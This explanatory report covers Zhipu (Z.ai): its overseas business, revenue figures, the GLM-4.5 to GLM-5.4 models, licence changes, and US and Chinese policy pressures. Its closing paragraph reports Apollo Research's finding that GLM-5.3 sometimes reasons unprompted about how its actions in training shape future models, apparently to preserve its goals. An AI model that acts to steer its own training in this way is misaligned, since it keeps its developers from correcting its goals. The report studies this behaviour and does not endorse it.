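Zixuan Li is responsible for much of the other business abroad. In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, he said he was in charge of global partnerships, the API and the Coding Plan. High Capacity's April podcast *Z.ai* (2026) introduced him as director of product for generative AI strategy and global partnerships, while the conference site Conffab, in *Zixuan Li*, calls him "Head of Z.ai". The second title presumably refers to the international brand, since Zhang Peng is the company's chief executive. Before joining, Li worked as a data scientist at Apple and did research at MIT on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend.

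Li told aiproem that he came up with the Coding Plan because customers who pay by use are not loyal. They can use Claude one day and Gemini the next, since they lose almost nothing by switching. A subscriber has already paid for the month and, like someone with a music subscription, may not mind using the plan only occasionally. Zhipu sells access to the model and lets subscribers use it in the tool they choose, including competitors' tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

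The cheapest plan cost about $3 a month in late 2025. By then Zhipu had 150,000 paying developers in 184 countries, who brought in more than RMB100 million a year, according to CGTN. That is only about RMB670 ($95) per developer. The number of paying developers had risen to 242,000 by the time Zhipu published its annual results in March 2026. Li mentioned users in India, Indonesia and the United States, including a start-up using the plan to write software that recognizes recyclable bottles.

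Foreign developers also help Zhipu's reputation, which Li considers valuable at home as well as abroad. He therefore works with platforms that foreign programmers already use: OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one service; Vercel, which hosts web applications; and Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Li also relies on frequent releases to keep large customers. He said that whenever they think of leaving, they find that Zhipu has released a better model.

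In August 2026, Zhipu anonymously released a new model, under the name Ox-Alpha, on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode. According to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement*, it became the most used model on both within a week. The company then revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Many developers had therefore chosen it without knowing that it came from a Chinese company on the Entity List, so neither the Z.ai name nor the listing could have affected its early popularity.

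Users of the online service send questions and often code to Zhipu's systems. Li acknowledged in December 2025 that some customers will not accept this, although he was speaking mainly about large Chinese companies. He suggested zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep what customers send. Since September 2026, Zhipu has offered customers the option not to have their data retained. They still have to trust the company to honour this, because they cannot see what happens on its servers. Those who need more certainty can run the open weights themselves.

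### How much money comes from abroad

On-premises sales outside mainland China made up 9.8% of Zhipu's total revenue of RMB190.9 million in the first half of 2025. CGTN reported that 11.6% of the company's revenue came from overseas, including 11.1% from Southeast Asia, but those percentages are shares of on-premises revenue, which was RMB161.8 million.

The foreign share was probably higher than 9.8%, because Zhipu did not break down its online revenue of RMB29.1 million by region, and some of that must have come from abroad. Even if all of it had, about three quarters of Zhipu's total revenue would still have come from mainland China.

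Knowledge Atlas Technology gave no regional figures for 2025 as a whole, explaining that its revenue came "substantially" from customers in China. It wrote in the same document that its business covered 218 countries and regions. Both statements can be true, because a country may count as covered even if only a few programmers there pay $3 a month.

The growth since then has come from the online business. Online revenue reached RMB825.2 million in the first half of 2026, more than 28 times as much as a year earlier, and made up 86.5% of total revenue. Its gross margin turned positive, at 24.6%. On-premises revenue fell by a fifth to RMB128.7 million, and its gross margin fell from 59.1% to 37.9%. Zhipu wrote in its *Interim Results Announcement* that it had deliberately reduced on-premises licensing and become more selective about such work. It will continue to install models for large companies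 and public institutions, but now regards this work as a supplementary source of revenue.

Sovereign AI installations for foreign governments brought in less than 13.5% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026, because that was the share from all on-premises customers, many of whom were certainly Chinese. Zhipu may also earn money by sharing revenue with foreign computing platforms, but it has not reported any such income separately.

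Zhipu again published no regional breakdown for the first half of 2026, so the foreign share of revenue from its online business, its largest source of revenue, is unknown. That share could by now be large. The 2025 accounts described the company's main activity as providing model services "in the PRC" (China), and the 2026 interim accounts omit those words. The omission may reflect growing foreign sales or only a change of wording.

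## The open-weight models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu earns most of its revenue by selling online access to its models, yet it lets anyone download most of the important ones for free. Americans may download them too, because the Entity List does not restrict what Zhipu publishes. The current series began with GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025, six months after the listing, and had reached GLM-5.4 by late November 2026.

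### GLM-4.5

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by the GLM-4.5 Team at Zhipu and Tsinghua University, describes the first of these models. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of its layers contain 160 small sub-networks called experts. A routing step picks eight for each token, and one additional expert always runs. The model has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion (9%) are active for any one token.

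This design saves computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so GLM-4.5 needs about 64 billion, while a model of the same size without experts would need 710 billion. The design does not save memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all 355 billion parameters have to stay in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 710 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a company would need at least six of these chips, and more to leave room for users' text. Storing each parameter in eight bits halves the memory needed, usually with a small loss of quality.

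The team trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, at first mostly from English and Chinese web pages and then with a larger share of code, mathematics and science. In later stages, it added whole code repositories, machine-written solutions to hard problems, and records of AI agents at work, and raised the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Finally, it trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation, and used their answers to train a single model that can either reason at length or reply immediately.

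The specialists learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The team compared the reward for each attempt with the average for its group of attempts. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore switched late in training to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512. A small test model kept improving after switching to these problems, while one that stayed with moderately hard problems levelled off.

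GLM-4.5 scored 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software, and 91.0% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. It ranked third in the team's own comparison of models, based on average scores across twelve tests, with half as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1. These were strong results for an open-weight model in July 2025, though later models have scored much higher.

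### From GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.4

Zhipu has since released a new main model every two or three months. Until the summer of 2026 it released them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models with almost no conditions.

| Model | First available | Parameters in billions: total (active) | Context in tokens | Licence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 (32) | 128,000 | MIT | At launch |
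| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 355 (32) | 200,000 | MIT | At launch |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | about 355 (32) | 200,000 | MIT | At launch |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744 (40) | 200,000 | MIT | At launch |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 744 (40) | 200,000 | MIT | At launch |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | 753 (40) | 1 million | MIT | 16 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Summer 2026 | 753 (40) | 1 million | Zhipu's own | Later, by early September |
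| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | about 750 | 1 million | Not announced | Planned |

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 first to subscribers to its Coding Plan, TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported. It promised to open the API after a safety evaluation and to release the weights later "in a responsible way", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December and was priced the same as the previous model's, IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reported. The weights do not appear to be out yet. Zhipu has also kept some lesser models closed, including GLM-5 Turbo, a faster version of GLM-5 that VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* described as proprietary.

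GLM-5 brought the largest increase in size. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, put the model's training data at 28.5 trillion tokens. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, but the company's statement to shareholders about Chinese chips covered only running the model.

GLM-5 also reduces the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 200,000 tokens requires about 20 billion comparisons each time the step runs. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* explains that Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. A quick scoring step picks out the earlier tokens that seem relevant, and the full calculation runs only on those. If it picked 2,000 for each token, the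 full calculation would need at most 400 million comparisons, in addition to the scoring. This particularly helps coding agents, which have to work with a large program and a long record of their own actions.

Zhipu also changed how it runs reinforcement learning. One attempt at a programming task may take a minute and another several hours, so chips sit idle if they have to wait for a whole batch to finish. The GLM-4.5 Team had already divided its chips into two groups, one producing attempts continuously and the other updating the model. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 on attempts one at a time as they came in, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

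These methods can improve a model considerably without training a new base model. In the model card published with GLM-5.3, Zhipu said that it had used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. The score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. This approach suits a developer short of computing power, since later training usually needs less of it.

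GLM-5.4 uses a different design, which Zhipu calls a Loop Transformer. The model passes each token through the same group of layers several times, so it does more calculation without more parameters or the memory to hold them. Zhipu claims that this makes a model of 750 billion parameters as capable as one of two to three trillion. The evidence for this claim is thin. 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the only figures Zhipu gave for the design came from a test model with 30 billion parameters.

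### Outside rankings

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked GLM-5 first among open-weight models in February 2026. In Chatbot Arena, GLM-5 ranked first among open models but eleventh overall. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that by June, GLM-5.2 ranked third among all available models on Artificial Analysis's main index. Zhipu may have gained a place or two because Anthropic had just withdrawn its strongest models.

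GLM-5.3 did better still on one of the firm's tests, GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional work. It scored 1,769, against 1,743 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 1,739 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, 1,730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,682 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. If the ratings work like those in chess, GLM-5.3's 26-point lead over Fable 5 means it would win about 54% of direct comparisons, so the two were nearly level. The leading American laboratories have since released stronger models.

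Artificial Analysis ran that test, but Zhipu chose to publish the result on the model card, and it ran most of the other tests listed there itself. For two of those, it replaced the original checks against cheating with its own, saying the originals had rejected valid work. That may well be true, but the change makes the scores harder to compare with other developers' results. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9, behind Kimi K3 at 67.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7. The results overall put GLM-5.3 close to the best closed models of the summer, and ahead of them on some tasks.

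### What Zhipu gains and loses by publishing weights

An open model can spread through firms that Zhipu has never dealt with, while a closed one reaches customers only through its developer or a company that has a contract with it. Users downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in a single month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had already made 37 compressed versions of it. Nvidia, which cannot freely sell Zhipu its best chips, has published instructions for running GLM-5.3 on two of its DGX Station computers. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Nvidia's figure of about 464 gigabytes for a version compressed to roughly four bits per parameter. The uncompressed model would take up about 1,500 gigabytes.

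Foreign hosting also helps with Zhipu's shortage of chips and with some customers' reluctance to send data to a Chinese company. If an American cloud company runs the model, the cloud company supplies the chips and the data need not reach Zhipu.

Zhipu can still earn money from its open-weight models. In October 2026, Amazon added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models, and agreed to pay Zhipu a share of the revenue based on usage (吕, 2026, *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成*). This is the clearest example so far of a large foreign company paying for Zhipu's technology. Zhipu's shares rose more than 5% on the morning of the news, to HK$702, still less than half the price it had set for a sale of new shares in July.

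The main cost of releasing the weights is lost revenue. A business that downloads the weights and runs them itself pays Zhipu nothing, and 吕 noted that this could draw customers away from the paid service. Other cloud companies can also sell access to the same model, which limits what Zhipu can charge. Anthropic avoids this problem when it sells Claude through Amazon, because customers cannot run the model themselves.

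Zhipu changed its licence for GLM-5.3, possibly in part as a response to this. Under the new terms, a company that sells access to models and whose group has revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve months "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model commercially. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, criticized the clause for not defining "affiliates", which makes it hard for some firms to know whether it applies to them. They described the change as part of a wider trend in which leading Chinese developers are tightening their licences while Google and Meta have adopted more permissive ones.

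The clause gives Zhipu something to bargain with, a right to review Amazon or Microsoft, though it does not require payment. The Entity List could complicate a review, because an American company might need an export licence to show Zhipu controlled technical information about its systems.

### The answer to Washington in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Creative Collaboration's *Zhipu jumps as Wall Street bets on China’s open AI* (2026) described a withdrawal from all foreign users, while Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, wrote that the directive led Anthropic to disable the models for every customer worldwide.

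Zhipu made GLM-5.2 available to its subscribers the next day and promised to publish the weights within days. *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026) gives a rough translation of the announcement, which referred to leading models that "suddenly become unavailable" and offered GLM-5.2 as an alternative. Zhipu must have finished most of the work on the model well before the directive, but it skilfully used the directive to promote the release. Its shares closed about 33% higher on the Monday.

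The argument holds for those who run the weights on their own machines, because neither Washington nor Zhipu can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 in a company's data centre in Jakarta. Subscribers to the Coding Plan are in much the same position as Anthropic's customers, since Zhipu could end their access at any time, by choice or on orders from Beijing. A company that downloads one model also has no guarantee that it will be able to download the next one.

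Chinese models were already popular abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most used models on OpenRouter in the previous week came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Zhipu was not among them, even though its models ranked higher in tests than in usage there.

### Tang Jie's case for openness

Tang Jie, the founder, made a more general argument in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, which 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) published in full. He believes that real security comes from many people building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, not from closing the technology off. He argued that advanced AI should not belong to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it back at any moment. He pointed to GLM-5.2's MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model. Zhipu dropped that licence with its next main model, within about two months.

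Tang has a point about supervision. Outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they reach only through a company's website, and they can publish their findings without the company's permission. The law firm Baker McKenzie agrees that open models are generally easier to audit, but warns that developers cannot control them and that people who want to misuse them can more easily remove the safeguards. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a published model, Zhipu may correct it in the next version, but it cannot remove the flaw from copies that others have already downloaded.

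Zhipu wrote that GLM-5.3's ability in computer security had grown faster than it expected. In ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. The best model in the comparison completed 293. Zhipu published the weights after delaying them by about two weeks because of the security risk. A delay can give defenders time to use the model to find and repair flaws first, but two weeks is short for most organizations.

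Tang also wrote in the letter that Zhipu had held since its founding that AI must serve human welfare and "national strategy", and that he wanted its work to help protect national security. These statements bear on Zhipu's place on the US Entity List. Chinese executives often write in such terms, and the letter mentions no work for the armed forces, but the statements fit poorly with the view that Zhipu is a purely commercial company.

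### Beijing's possible limits

A few days before the letter, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance had attended the talks, according to the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Popa (2026) called Tang's timing awkward in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*.

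Quartz (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce convened the meetings, where officials and companies discussed both closed and open-weight models. They also considered treating the theft or unauthorized disclosure of AI technology as a breach of national security law, and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI companies. Reuters found no timetable and no certainty that Beijing would adopt any of these proposals.

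Beijing has reasons both to allow and to restrict the open release of Chinese models. The research firm Trivium China (2026) warned that cutting off all foreign access to new models could badly damage China's competitiveness. It also pointed out that if a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to their own country's best models could use it to attack China. Baker McKenzie expects China to compromise by keeping good models open and holding back the most advanced. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has cautioned that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models may not last.

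Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights after the talks, so the talks had not stopped such releases by September. A limit like the one Baker McKenzie describes would affect Zhipu more than most companies, because its reputation abroad depends on publishing its best models. Zhipu could then face both American controls on what it buys and Chinese controls on what it offers abroad.

### Zhipu's safety record

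When Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish by February 2025 a framework for managing severe risks. The framework should define when a risk becomes intolerable, and the signatories agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

Tang's letter and the GLM-5.3 model card both deal with safety, but neither meets this standard. The card gives detailed results on computer attacks, but no score at which Zhipu would keep a model closed. Tang called safety the part of his research plan he most wanted to stress. He promised to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its decisions. That would be about three times Zhipu's total research and development spending in 2025. He gave no date for the spending,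 though he described the wider plan as a two-year effort. Under the same plan, AI systems would train themselves and rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that progress no longer depends on the speed of human engineers.

Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models. According to Apollo, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.
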